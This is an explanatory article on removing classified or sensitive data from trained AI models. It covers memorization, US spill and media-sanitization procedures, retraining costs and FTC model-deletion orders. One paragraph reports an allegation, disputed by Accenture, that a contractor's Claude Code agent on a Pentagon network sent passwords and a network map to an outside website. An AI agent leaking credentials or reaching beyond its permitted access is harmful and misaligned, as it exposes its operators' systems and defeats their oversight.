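# Removing classified or sensitive data from trained AI models

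## How secret data gets into a model's weights

AI models acquire their abilities from training data, which consists of large amounts of text, images and other records that a developer runs through the model. If some of that data was secret, traces of it can remain in the finished model, and a user may be able to extract them. Governments and their contractors have long dealt with secret information on the wrong computer by finding the file, erasing it and checking that it is gone, but a trained model contains no such file. Specialists disagree about what to do instead. Some would retrain the model without the data or destroy the model. Others would adjust the existing model until the data's influence disappears, restrict it to people with the right clearance, or design models from the start so that the sensitive parts can be removed.

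### Classified information and spills

In the United States, classified information is government information that an authorized official has determined would damage national security if disclosed. It is marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in rising order of expected damage. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but law or policy requires agencies and contractors to protect it. It can include information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Many CUI documents still carry an older marking, "for official use only".

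To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", according to *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a US Department of Defense (DoD) training sheet. Need-to-know means that the person's own work calls for the information.

Spillage, or a spill, is the transfer of classified or controlled information onto a system not approved to hold it. A common example is an email with a Secret attachment sent over an unclassified network. DoD guidance instructs leaders to notify the information owner, the agency or official responsible for the material, who then has a say in the remedy. Under the same guidance, leaked information stays classified even after it becomes public, so a model trained on the public web can take in information that is still classified.

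### What training does with a document

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the program processes a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token that came next. The loss is about 3.0 when *p* is 5 percent and about 0.7 when it is 50 percent.

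Gradient descent is the rule that brings the loss down. For each weight the program works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. It then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a slope of 0.02, a weight of 0.031200 becomes 0.031198. The same step changes most of the other weights by varying tiny amounts, and afterwards the model gives the right token a slightly higher probability. The program then moves on to other text without storing a copy of the passage in the model.

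In practice, a developer averages the slopes over a batch of perhaps several million tokens before each update, so one document's effect is combined with those of thousands of others. Each later step starts from weights that the document has already helped change, so its slopes differ slightly from what they would have been without the document. To subtract the document later, an engineer would have to know both its original effect and how the rest of the run would have gone without it. *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a US defense contractor, compares the result to a massive spreadsheet that makes sense only to the model, and states that a single document changes millions or even billions of weights in a way that would be "incredibly difficult or impossible to track and undo".

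Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and uses trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's manuals. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training. If any stage included data it should not have, the result is a contaminated model, and every later checkpoint and fine-tuned version made from it is also contaminated.

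Although training averages over many examples, the weights can still store information particular to some of them, which is called memorization. The amount memorized varies greatly from one text to another, and repetition increases it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that models keep no copies of their training data, and compares the model to a teacher who can explain ideas without reproducing the original materials. This is right in that the model contains no folder of documents, but it is too reassuring. On the same page, OpenAI explains that it removes duplicate content "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", a risk that could not exist if the weights never held anything specific.

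### Prompts, retrieval stores and weights

An employee who pastes a secret paragraph into a chatbot has caused a spill but has not yet changed any weights. The paragraph is part of the prompt, the text the model works from when it answers, and answering does not change the weights. A log usually remains on the provider's servers, but it is an ordinary file that the provider can delete. OpenAI, for example, deletes chats within 30 days after a user clears them, unless it has already removed identifying details and detached the chats from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons.

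Many organizations also use retrieval-augmented generation, which connects a model to a searchable library of documents outside the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes an imaginary intelligence analyst covering Iraq who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library that the analyst is cleared to use, passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers, and often deletes the exchange when the session ends. It can't answer the analyst's questions about agents in China, because the library has no such files and the model was never trained on them. Access rules can apply the need-to-know principle to each user, and an administrator can delete a misplaced report from the library and its index.

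Everyone who queries a model uses the same weights, whatever their clearance, and no entry in the weights corresponds to a particular document. Retraining, unlearning and the other remedies for a contaminated model address only the weights. Logs and retrieval stores can be hard to clean for practical reasons, such as backups or an uncooperative provider, but the usual procedures for restricting access and deleting records still make sense there. An uploaded document gets from the log into the weights only if the provider later trains on it.

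### Routes into the training data

Providers often train on what users type. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to use chats for training by default, some kept them indefinitely, and the material could include uploaded files. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts or its API. Opting out covers only new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

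The public web is a second, much larger source. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect leaked material along with everything else. King and colleagues note that scraping has already brought data from breaches into models. WikiLeaks began posting US diplomatic cables in 2010, many of them classified, and other sites copied them widely. OpenAI says that it does not intentionally collect data from the dark web or from behind paywalls, and that it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. Its published list of filters does not include classification markings. It may screen for them anyway, but that would miss a leaked document that someone has retyped or summarized without the markings.

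Organizations that hold secrets can introduce them into a model by fine-tuning it. A contractor that fine-tunes a model on its own files relies on their markings to keep secrets out, and one wrongly marked annex is enough to let secret data in. Ahmadi and colleagues ran a small test of incomplete cleaning. They took 15 internal design documents for a software product and treated the name of its underlying engine as the secret. Nine of the documents revealed the name. The researchers scrubbed four of the nine, removing about 70 percent of all the references. They then turned the set into 1,568 questions and answers and used them to fine-tune a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The average loss fell from 2.71 to 1.27, which means that the typical probability of the right token rose from about 7 to about 28 percent. When the researchers asked what software the product was built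 on, the fine-tuned model output the engine's name.

Five of the documents still contained the secret, so the model did not need to deduce anything, although the paper presents the result as a sign of how well models defeat redaction. The test used only one question, so it gives little evidence of how often such leaks happen, but it does show how a few overlooked files can expose a secret.

Secret data can also get in without a mistake in handling any individual file, because items that are unclassified on their own can become classified in combination. DoD warns its leaders to watch for this when they compile information. In 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese news report, former US National Security Agency hacker Jake Williams gives the example that the locations of hazardous materials and the weak points of the buildings that store them may each be unclassified, but together they reveal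 something far more sensitive. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, told the news site ClearanceJobs that combining several sources of CUI can push the result to Secret or higher, and that language models make this possible on unclassified systems. Ahmadi and colleagues expect some models to rise in classification this way until they are useless for their original purpose. Such cases are especially hard to clean up because there is no single document that should have been excluded.

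### Two reported incidents

The first case concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US federal networks. According to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Four officials told Politico that none of the files were classified and that the agency's sensors had flagged the uploads in August. CISA responded that he had permission to use ChatGPT, with departmental "controls in place", and had last done so in mid-July. Officials at CISA's parent department reviewed the uploads for possible harm, but their conclusions are unclear.

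Politico added that anything uploaded to the public version "can be used to help answer prompts from other users". That follows only if OpenAI trained on the material, which would depend on the account's settings, which Politico did not report. In a letter to the agency, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about "removing the documents from their platform", and if not, why not (Grassley, 2026). Asking for removal makes sense for logged conversations, but if the documents had already been used in training, deleting them from the platform would not change the weights.

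The second case became public in October 2026, when the magazine WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Constantin (2026) writes in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* that the system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), is used by several intelligence agencies, and runs on the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. The agent operated there for two months and apparently sent the contractor's passwords and a network map to an outside website with a known security flaw. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, but it has not named the investigator. The Defense Department does not comment on its networks. Bot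 Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) notes that the allegations rest on anonymous sources.

A coding agent of this kind ordinarily sends the code and files it is working on to the developer's servers as prompts. For the question of weights, this matters more than the credentials that the press coverage focuses on. In *Data policies*, Anthropic says that it trains on coding sessions from personal accounts when the user's setting allows it, while commercial customers and users of its government service fall under separate terms. With that permission, Anthropic keeps the data for five years. Even without it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may use sessions flagged by its safety systems to train models for its safeguards team. The published accounts do not give the contractor's setting or say how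 much CUI, if any, passed through the sessions.

There is no public evidence that data from either incident reached a model's weights, and the material was sensitive, not classified. As of early December 2026, there is also no publicly confirmed case of a classified spill into any model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because DoD tells its senior leaders neither to confirm nor to deny the validity of classified information that appears in the media, and an agency that named a contaminated model would be telling adversaries where to look. Leaked documents stay classified, so models trained on broad web crawls have probably already taken in some classified material without anyone declaring a spill.

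### A worked example: one report in 15 trillion tokens

An invented case with realistic sizes makes the remedies easier to compare. A 40-page report classified Secret, 20,000 tokens long, leaks onto the web. A crawler collects a copy from each of three sites, and their layouts differ enough that the developer's search for duplicates misses them. The developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including all three copies, and releases it. Four months later, someone discovers the report in the training data.

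Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens that include three copies of a secret 20,000-token report. The copies total 60,000 tokens, or one in every 250 million. With batches of 16 million tokens, training takes about 940,000 steps. If each copy falls within a different batch, the report enters directly into three of those steps and makes up one eight-hundredth of the batch each time. The model could still retain some of the report despite this small share. Its weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, while the report takes up roughly 80 kilobytes as plain text. The weights are far too small to hold all 15 trillion tokens, which would take up about 60 terabytes, but they have ample room for this report. Whether the model has retained any of it has to be measured.

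Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set, which here is the three copies. The retain set is the rest of the training data, whose effects should stay. Exact unlearning means producing a model as if the developer had never used the forget set. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two training runs on identical data produce different weights, and no single set of weights is correct. Exact unlearning therefore requires a procedure that produces any given model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch without the three copies necessarily meets this requirement, but it repeats most or all of the original computation.

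Approximate unlearning changes the model's existing 70 billion weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had not seen the report. For instance, a developer might briefly train the model further to lower the probability it assigns to the report's sentences while keeping its predictions on other text steady.

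## How defense organizations clean up a classified data spill

The US procedure for classified spills comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that sets security rules for government systems handling classified information. Its *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006) requires agencies and their contractors to have a spill procedure. Its *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), usually called Instruction 1001, lists the minimum steps. The steps cover spills on any computer system, but if the owner has no government contract, agencies apply them only "to the extent practical". A commercial developer whose crawler picked up a leaked Secret report would often have no such contract.

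Instruction 1001 is old but appears to still be in force. It has no known published successor, and STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department checklist dated December 4, 2025, still cites both CNSS documents. These citations are only modest evidence, because the checklist also cites the fourth revision of a federal catalogue of security controls, even though the fifth came out in 2020.

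### From notification to damage assessment

Suppose an analyst emails a Secret attachment to five colleagues over an unclassified network. Under Instruction 1001, the organization must immediately notify the information owner, the site's managers for computer security and classified material, and the responsible incident response center. Staff then make a preliminary inquiry into whether the attachment was lost, possibly compromised, or disclosed without authorization.

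If the inquiry points to a spill, staff must contain it at once. In this case they might disconnect the six computers, block the message on the mail server and suspend any backups that would copy it again. CNSS also expects them to consider preserving evidence and to keep operations running, taking into account how sensitive the information is and how soon it will go out of date. Under the 2006 policy, all affected media (the devices that store the data) count as classified at the level of the spilled information until the organization completes its spill process, so the six unclassified computers temporarily count as Secret. If the government treated training on a Secret report as a spill, every drive holding the resulting model would also count as Secret under this rule.

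A formal inquiry follows. The inquiry team includes the information owner, the security managers, the response center and, where appropriate, law enforcement. It has to answer at least 15 questions, including when the spill occurred, what caused it, which servers the information passed through, where the information is now and who had access to it. The team also checks whether the information was properly classified.

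Some of these questions have good answers for a trained model. If the developer recorded the order in which it used its data, the team can find the training step at which the report first entered, and checkpoints from before that step are free of it. Another question is whether further inquiry would increase the damage. With a model it could, because a tester who asks a contaminated model about a Secret report may get Secret text back, which creates a new copy in the test log.

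Once the team knows the extent of the spill and the "exact location(s)" of the information, it sends the information owner a final report with recommendations for preventing a recurrence. The owner and the head of the agency where the spill happened then assess the risk together and decide how to reduce it. If the inquiry finds a loss, a possible compromise or an unauthorized disclosure, the government must also determine the extent of the damage to national security. For a contaminated model, the team could give the exact location of every file of weights that the developer controls, but not the location of the spilled information within those files.

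### The seven remedies

Instruction 1001 lists seven procedures that may be appropriate:

1. Delete the spilled information with the operating system.
2. Relabel the media at the correct classification and move them to a suitable environment.
3. Remove the information by technical means that the organization has approved, so that nobody can recover it.
4. Erase the operating system, the programs and all the data files.
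5. Erase the partition tables and drive formats, which record how a drive is divided and organized.
6. Erase and sanitize the media.
7. Forfeit the media, so that the organization gives them up altogether.

Ordinary deletion is weak. SNIA's *Media Sanitization*, a page from a storage industry association, explains that it may remove only the pointers to a file and leave the data in place. CNSS nevertheless includes it, because the right remedy depends on the circumstances. The instruction names six factors:

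- the gap between the classification of the information and the level for which the system is approved
- the information owner's requirements
- the cost of the cleanup and of replacing the media
- the effect on operations
- any earlier agreement between the owner's organization and the one that caused the spill
- how well the procedure is likely to work

Deletion might be enough for a Top Secret file on a Secret network, where every user already has a clearance, but if the same file were on a home computer, the owner might have to give up the drive. The 2006 policy also requires the people deciding to "realistically consider" the harm that disclosure could cause.

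Cost usually favors harsh remedies, because a new drive costs little compared with the work of cleaning an old one. For a large model, cost favors milder remedies, because retraining is so expensive.

Some of the seven remedies apply to model weights more easily than others. Deleting or removing only the spilled information (the first and third remedies) would require finding it among billions of numbers that are also used for other information and tasks. Erasing or forfeiting everything is possible, but the organization would lose the model. Relabeling is the easiest to apply because it leaves the data in place and changes who may use it. It is the precedent for keeping a contaminated model and raising its classification.

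Paragraph 10 of the instruction also lets an agency delay sanitization until the affected systems leave its control, provided the spill happened in space the agency controls and the information owner does not decide otherwise. Until then, the agency must isolate the spill and keep unauthorized people out. It may overwrite the affected parts of a disk so that the machine can be used again, but it must still sanitize the media when it releases them.

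An agency that had trained a contaminated model on its own servers could therefore put off the problem for years. Restricting access to the hardware is enough to isolate a disk, but the agency would also have to restrict queries to the model, because any answer could include part of the report. Paragraph 10 gives no such grace period to a commercial developer that trained its model outside agency-controlled space.

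### Clear, purge, destroy and cryptographic erase

The standard vocabulary for sanitization comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST's guidelines do not bind national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve them, but the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) defines the terms very similarly in its own glossary.

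NIST's glossary defines *sanitization* as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". NIST's guidelines distinguish three methods by how much effort to recover the data they withstand and by what they leave of the device.

Clearing is the lightest method. NIST's glossary entry *clear* defines it as replacing the data in every storage location a user can address, usually by overwriting it. This protects against simple recovery tools used through the device's normal interface, but it can miss data that the interface does not reach. In the July 2025 draft of the guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900. The drive moves data around to spread the wear, so old data can remain in the other 124 gigabytes after the user has overwritten the 900.

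Purging must make data unrecoverable even with the best available laboratory techniques, which the draft assumes a hostile state may have. The device may still be reusable afterward. Destruction meets the same standard but leaves the device unable to store data again. According to NIST's glossary entry *media sanitization*, the final edition defines all media sanitization by the laboratory standard. Read strictly, that definition would exclude clearing, although the guidelines still count clearing as a sanitization method.

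Cryptographic erase is a form of purging that leaves the encrypted data in place. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with a secret key. NIST's glossary entry *CE* describes the technique as sanitizing one or more of the keys that protect the data, which makes the data unreadable. This typically takes a fraction of a second. According to the draft, operators should not use it if sensitive data reached the drive before encryption was turned on, and they must destroy every copy of the key, including backups. If a drive encrypts different sections with different keys, the operator can erase one section and keep the rest.

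A developer that encrypts its weights could erase a whole model by destroying the key, but it could not erase a single report this way because the report has no key of its own. To erase only the sensitive material, the developer would have to keep it in a separate part of the model, with its own key, from the start.

### Effort, scope and media with no known method

NIST ties sanitization to a level of effort, so the same drive can be clean enough for one threat and not for another. This also applies to models. Typing questions into a hosted chatbot is roughly like using a drive's normal interface, while having the weights, and being able to inspect them or train them further, is closer to examining the drive in a laboratory. A model that never repeats the Secret report to chatbot users has passed something like the test for clearing, but that is little evidence that a hostile state with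 a copy of the weights couldn't recover the text.

Under the draft, the operation may also expand to all the user data on the device if an operator cannot sanitize the sensitive data separately. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to sanitize the whole device wherever possible, because it is hard to confirm that data from one area did not end up in another. For example, a drive may have copied a failing block elsewhere without the user's knowledge. They warn that the owner may have to destroy media so new that nobody has yet worked out an effective way to sanitize them.

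Applied to weights, both rules favor retraining or destruction, because no standards body has approved a way to remove a single document. But this is an argument by analogy, since the guidelines concern storage devices, and the draft also contains a passage that supports partial removal. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider partial sanitization worthwhile when the only alternative is none. Their example is a data center drive that holds several customers' files when one customer leaves. The operator can remove that customer's data and keep the rest, provided that it keeps possession of the drive and trusts the removal mechanism. An agency that meant to keep using a contaminated model anyway could similarly defend unlearning as a way to reduce the risk, but not as proof that the report was gone.

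### Physical standards for destroying media

According to NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the new edition leaves nearly all technical detail to an industry standard (IEEE 2883), National Security Agency (NSA) specifications or another standard that the organization has approved. The NSA's rules are the strictest of those described here. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (Policy Manual 9-12), dated February 19, 2026, applies to the agency's own staff and contractors. The manual defines sanitization as removing information so that no known technique or analysis can recover it, and adds that the process leaves a storage device inoperable. A few of its methods are less destructive, such as cutting the power to memory that needs power to hold data.

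Where the manual sets no particle size, users must choose a machine from the NSA's lists of evaluated products. These lists also include other methods.

| Medium | Size of pieces | Burn above | Other methods in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 5 mm or smaller | 233 °C | Shredder from the NSA list |
| Punched tape | Set by listed machine | 233 °C | None |
| Magnetic tape | About 2 mm | 650 °C | Degaussing (erasure with a strong magnetic field) |
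| Magnetic hard drives | Set by listed machine | 670 °C | Degaussing, then bending the platters |
| Hybrid drives (magnetic and solid-state) | Set by listed machine | 670 °C | Separating the circuit board and treating each part by its own rules |
| Heat-assisted magnetic drives | Not an approved method | 670 °C | None |
| CDs | Set by listed machine | 600 °C | Grinding or embossing |
| DVDs and Blu-ray discs | Set by listed machine | 600 °C | None |
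| Solid-state drives and flash memory | Set by listed machine | 500 °C | None |
| Memory that needs power to keep its contents | Set by listed machine | 500 °C | Removing all power, including backup batteries, for an hour |
| Drums and fusers of toner printers | None given | 670 °C | Wiping the drum and burning the fuser |
| Monitors with a burned-in image | 50 mm or smaller | None given | Cleaning the inside of the tube (cathode-ray monitors only) |

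Older magnetic drives can be degaussed, but the NSA currently approves only incineration for heat-assisted drives, a recent kind of hard disk. The two look much the same, and the NSA manual warns that any hard drive made after 2020 may be heat-assisted. The restriction is probably because, as NIST's draft notes, some newer recording materials resist magnetic fields so well that existing degaussers may be too weak. Hybrid drives, which also look much like older drives, caused a similar problem earlier because a magnetic field does not erase their solid-state parts.

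After sanitization, the device's owner decides, based on the risk, whether to treat its remains as unclassified. The NSA calls this step administrative declassification. It applies only to the remains, so the information the device held stays classified.

### How anyone knows that it worked

NIST's draft separates verification from validation. Verification establishes that the technique ran to completion, for instance by examining the shredded pieces or an erasure tool's error messages. Validation is the decision that the technique was effective enough for the data in question. Under the draft, neither check needs to include a search of the device for leftover data unless the organization explicitly requires it. The operator then fills in a certificate with the device's serial number, the method, the tool and the names of the people who checked the work.

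This works because engineers understand how heat, shredding or a strong magnetic field affects a given kind of device. If an approved furnace has reduced a drive to ash, nobody needs to check whether a particular file survived. Engineers don't have a comparable understanding of unlearning. Evaluators can confirm from a log that an unlearning program finished, but they would still have to test the model for the report, and if they don't find it, they may only have asked the wrong questions.

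A separate control, IR-9 in NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems (SP 800-53), covers the whole response. Under it, an organization assigns people to respond to spills, identifies the information involved, and alerts the right staff through a channel the spill has not affected. It isolates the contaminated system, eradicates the information from it, and then looks for other systems the spill may have reached afterwards. Optional additions cover training, ways for staff to keep working during the cleanup, and what to do about people who saw information they were not authorized to see.

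When the spill involves a model, finding the other affected systems could take longer than any other step. Developers often fine-tune one model into several products, or train a smaller model on its answers. A model trained only on those answers has different weights, but it may still have learned part of the report if the answers contained that part.

### Destroying the weights or removing one document

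A complete copy of the 140-gigabyte model in the worked example fits on an ordinary solid-state drive, which an operator can easily destroy by putting it through a listed machine or burning it at more than 500 °C. The copy in the memory of the processors that run the model disappears when they lose power. If the weights are in rented cloud storage, the developer usually cannot reach the physical drives, and according to NIST's draft, cryptographic erase may then be the only workable option. The developer also has to find the backups, the later checkpoints and any copies held by partners. This may be slow, but existing procedures cover all of these copies unless the weights have been published for anyone to download.

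These procedures do not help an agency that wants to remove the report and keep the model. If the agency copies the weights to a new drive and burns the old one, it has sanitized the old drive by the NSA's standard, but the model on the new drive is identical and still contains anything it retained from the report. Overwriting some of the weights at random would damage the model's other abilities and might not remove what it retained. The table below compares what each step of the spill procedure assumes with what is true of weights.

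| Step | What it assumes | Do weights meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the information owner | An identifiable item with a known owner | Yes, if the developer finds the report in its training data. Often not, if the secret comes from combining unclassified items. |
| Isolate the affected media | Countable copies | Yes, if the developer controls every copy. No, once the weights are public. |
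| Trace the information and report its location | A known location | Only in part. The files have known locations, but the report has none within the weights. |
| Delete or overwrite the information | Separable data | No. The weights that the report influenced also support the model's other abilities. |
| Relabel the media and restrict access | Control over who uses them | Yes for an unpublished model, if the restriction also covers queries. |
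| Erase an encryption key | Sensitive data with a key of its own | Yes for a whole file of encrypted weights. No for one report within it. |
| Destroy the media | Countable copies, and contents the owner can afford to lose | Yes for an unpublished model, at the price of losing it. No for a published one. |
| Verify and validate the result | A checkable result | Yes for a destroyed drive. For the removal of one report, none of these standards provides a test. |
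| Assess the damage | A record of who had access | Only in part. Query logs may show what a hosted model disclosed, but nobody can log what people do with downloaded weights. |

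## The case for retraining or destroying the model

The spill procedures offer no way to remove a single report from a model's weights, so some specialists conclude that the developer should destroy the model and train another without the report. According to *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), the only alternative to retraining the entire model is to find every place where an example had an effect and cancel its influence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls retraining from scratch the "gold standard" for removal, though it is often prohibitively expensive.

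### The argument in steps

Applied to the Secret report in the worked example, the argument has five premises:

1. The developer trained the model on the report.
2. Training can store parts of a document in the weights.
3. Nobody can yet find everything that a particular document left in the weights, or confirm that a change to the weights has removed it.
4. A model that never trained on the report, or on anything derived from it, contains nothing from it.
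5. People without a Secret clearance may use a model only if its developer knows that it contains nothing from the report.

Nobody without a clearance may therefore use the contaminated model. A developer that wants to serve uncleared users has to replace it with a model that was not trained on the report, and a developer with no cleared staff has to destroy the contaminated one.

The first three premises are empirical. Training records can show whether the first is true, but the second has to be tested by experiment. The third is about the current state of research, so a new technique could make it false. The fourth is true almost by definition, but whether a given retraining run meets its condition is also an empirical question, because the data may still contain a summary of the report.

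The fifth premise is a policy that puts the burden of proof on the developer. The conclusion holds as long as nobody can rule out that the model memorized the report, even if testers question the model for weeks and find nothing. This policy is stricter than NIST's effort-based definition of sanitization and closer to the NSA's. Someone who prefers NIST's standard could accept the other four premises and still reject the conclusion.

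### Going back to a clean checkpoint

Retraining will produce a clean model only if the developer first finds every copy of the report in the training data. Its original search for duplicates missed these copies, so it would now have to search for distinctive runs of words, then for excerpts, translations and summaries. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025), a paper on evaluating unlearning, treats retraining without the offending data as a solution to contamination, but it also describes training sets as too large to vet thoroughly. If they are, the developer may not be able to complete the search that retraining depends on.

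If the developer logged the order of its training data, it can work out when each copy of the report entered training. Suppose the first copy entered at step 237,000 of 940,000, and the developer saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The developer can resume from the checkpoint at step 235,000, which predates any exposure, skip the three copies, and run the remaining 705,000 steps, three-quarters of the original run. If the data was randomly ordered, this still counts as exact unlearning, because training without the report could equally well have produced the weights at step 235,000.

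The developer then destroys all the later checkpoints, along with any fine-tuned versions and adapters (small sets of added weights, trained separately) built on them. It makes sense to keep one isolated copy until the damage assessment is finished, since tests on it can help show how much of the report users could have obtained.

Going back to a checkpoint saves only the training done before the first copy of the data appeared. If the order is random and there are *n* copies, the first appears on average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through the run. The developer can keep an average of half the run if there is one copy, a quarter if there are three, and about 3 percent if there are thirty. Repetition also increases memorization, so the developer saves less training in the cases where the model is more likely to have retained the data.

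Contamination during fine-tuning takes much less computation to reverse. The developer can return to the model that existed before fine-tuning, which was not trained on the report, and repeat only the last stage. If that stage used a billion tokens, it took one fifteen-thousandth of the computation of pretraining. If the contamination happened early in pretraining, the developer has to repeat most of pretraining and then all the fine-tuning and testing that followed.

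Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, suggest exploiting this difference by putting the data most likely to need removal near the end of training. They acknowledge that developers often don't know in advance which data that is. A developer crawling the web could hardly have predicted the leaked report, but an agency fine-tuning a model on its own files usually knows which ones are sensitive.

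### The price of a second training run

A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For each token, the program performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the slopes. For the model in the worked example, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

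Nvidia's H100, a processor (GPU) widely used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. In a large run, perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, is useful work. A single H100 would need about 1.6 × 10^10 seconds, or 4.4 million hours, to complete the training. Ten thousand of them would finish in 18 days.

GPU rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand price in November 2026 at $1.60 per GPU-hour for a group of chips that includes the H100 and older, less powerful models. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by a GPU rental company, cites a market median of $3.39 for the H100 alone and a top price of about $12.29. Amazon's cloud service charges $5.97 for capacity paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated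 October 2026).

| Price per GPU-hour | Retraining from scratch | Restarting a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | $7.0 million | $5.3 million |
| $3.39 | $14.8 million | $11.1 million |
| $5.97 | $26.1 million | $19.6 million |
| $12.29 | $53.8 million | $40.3 million |

The lowest price is probably unrealistic because the run needs thousands of fast chips on a fast network. Retraining from scratch would more plausibly cost roughly $15 million to $26 million, excluding staff, storage, failed attempts and later fine-tuning. Repeating a billion-token fine-tuning stage would cost about $1,000 at $3.39 an hour.

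Published figures for leading models are higher, and most are old. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a press report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". GPT-4 dates from 2023, but two intellectual property specialists still relied on the GPT-4 and Gemini figures in *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026). Retraining the model in the worked example would cost between a fifth and a third of the GPT-4 estimate. The largest models of 2026 may well cost far more than any of these.

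Access to processors may be a tighter limit than money. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a recent 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices and a rush for the big cloud companies' capacity. A developer can't use the same chips to retrain an old model and train a new one at the same time. But a developer already planning a successor can leave the report out of that model's data at very little extra cost, though it would have to restrict or withdraw the contaminated model until the successor was ready.

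### US orders to delete models

The best civilian precedent is a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It required Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested personal data from Facebook users, to destroy any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a model must be destroyed if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. Under such a rule, 60,000 tokens out of 15 trillion would be enough to require destroying the model.

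The FTC applied the same idea in 2021 to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In a letter to the World Privacy Forum, the FTC (2021) listed what the company had to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- face recognition data created without users' consent
- any models and algorithms developed even partly from users' photos.

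The company had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. Biometric Update reported that the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the FTC finalized the settlement.

The FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report because of public interest in the deletion. Everalbum, now called Paravision, filed the report in May 2022. In its only sentence about the deletion, the company said it had submitted its sworn statements on time. The order let the FTC demand records, interview willing staff and send investigators posing as customers, but the report mentions no outside inspection of the deletion.

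The next case, in 2022, involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected data from children through a weight-loss app. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy any models built on the children's data, again confirming under penalty of perjury that they had done so. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the FTC had not identified any such models or alleged that the companies had trained any. There may therefore have been no models to destroy.

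The remedy became more common in 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists settlements that year in which Amazon's camera company Ring and an education technology company had to delete algorithms or models. In December the FTC announced a proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The order also provided for independent assessments of the company's information security program, but the FTC mentioned no independent check of the deletion in its announcement.

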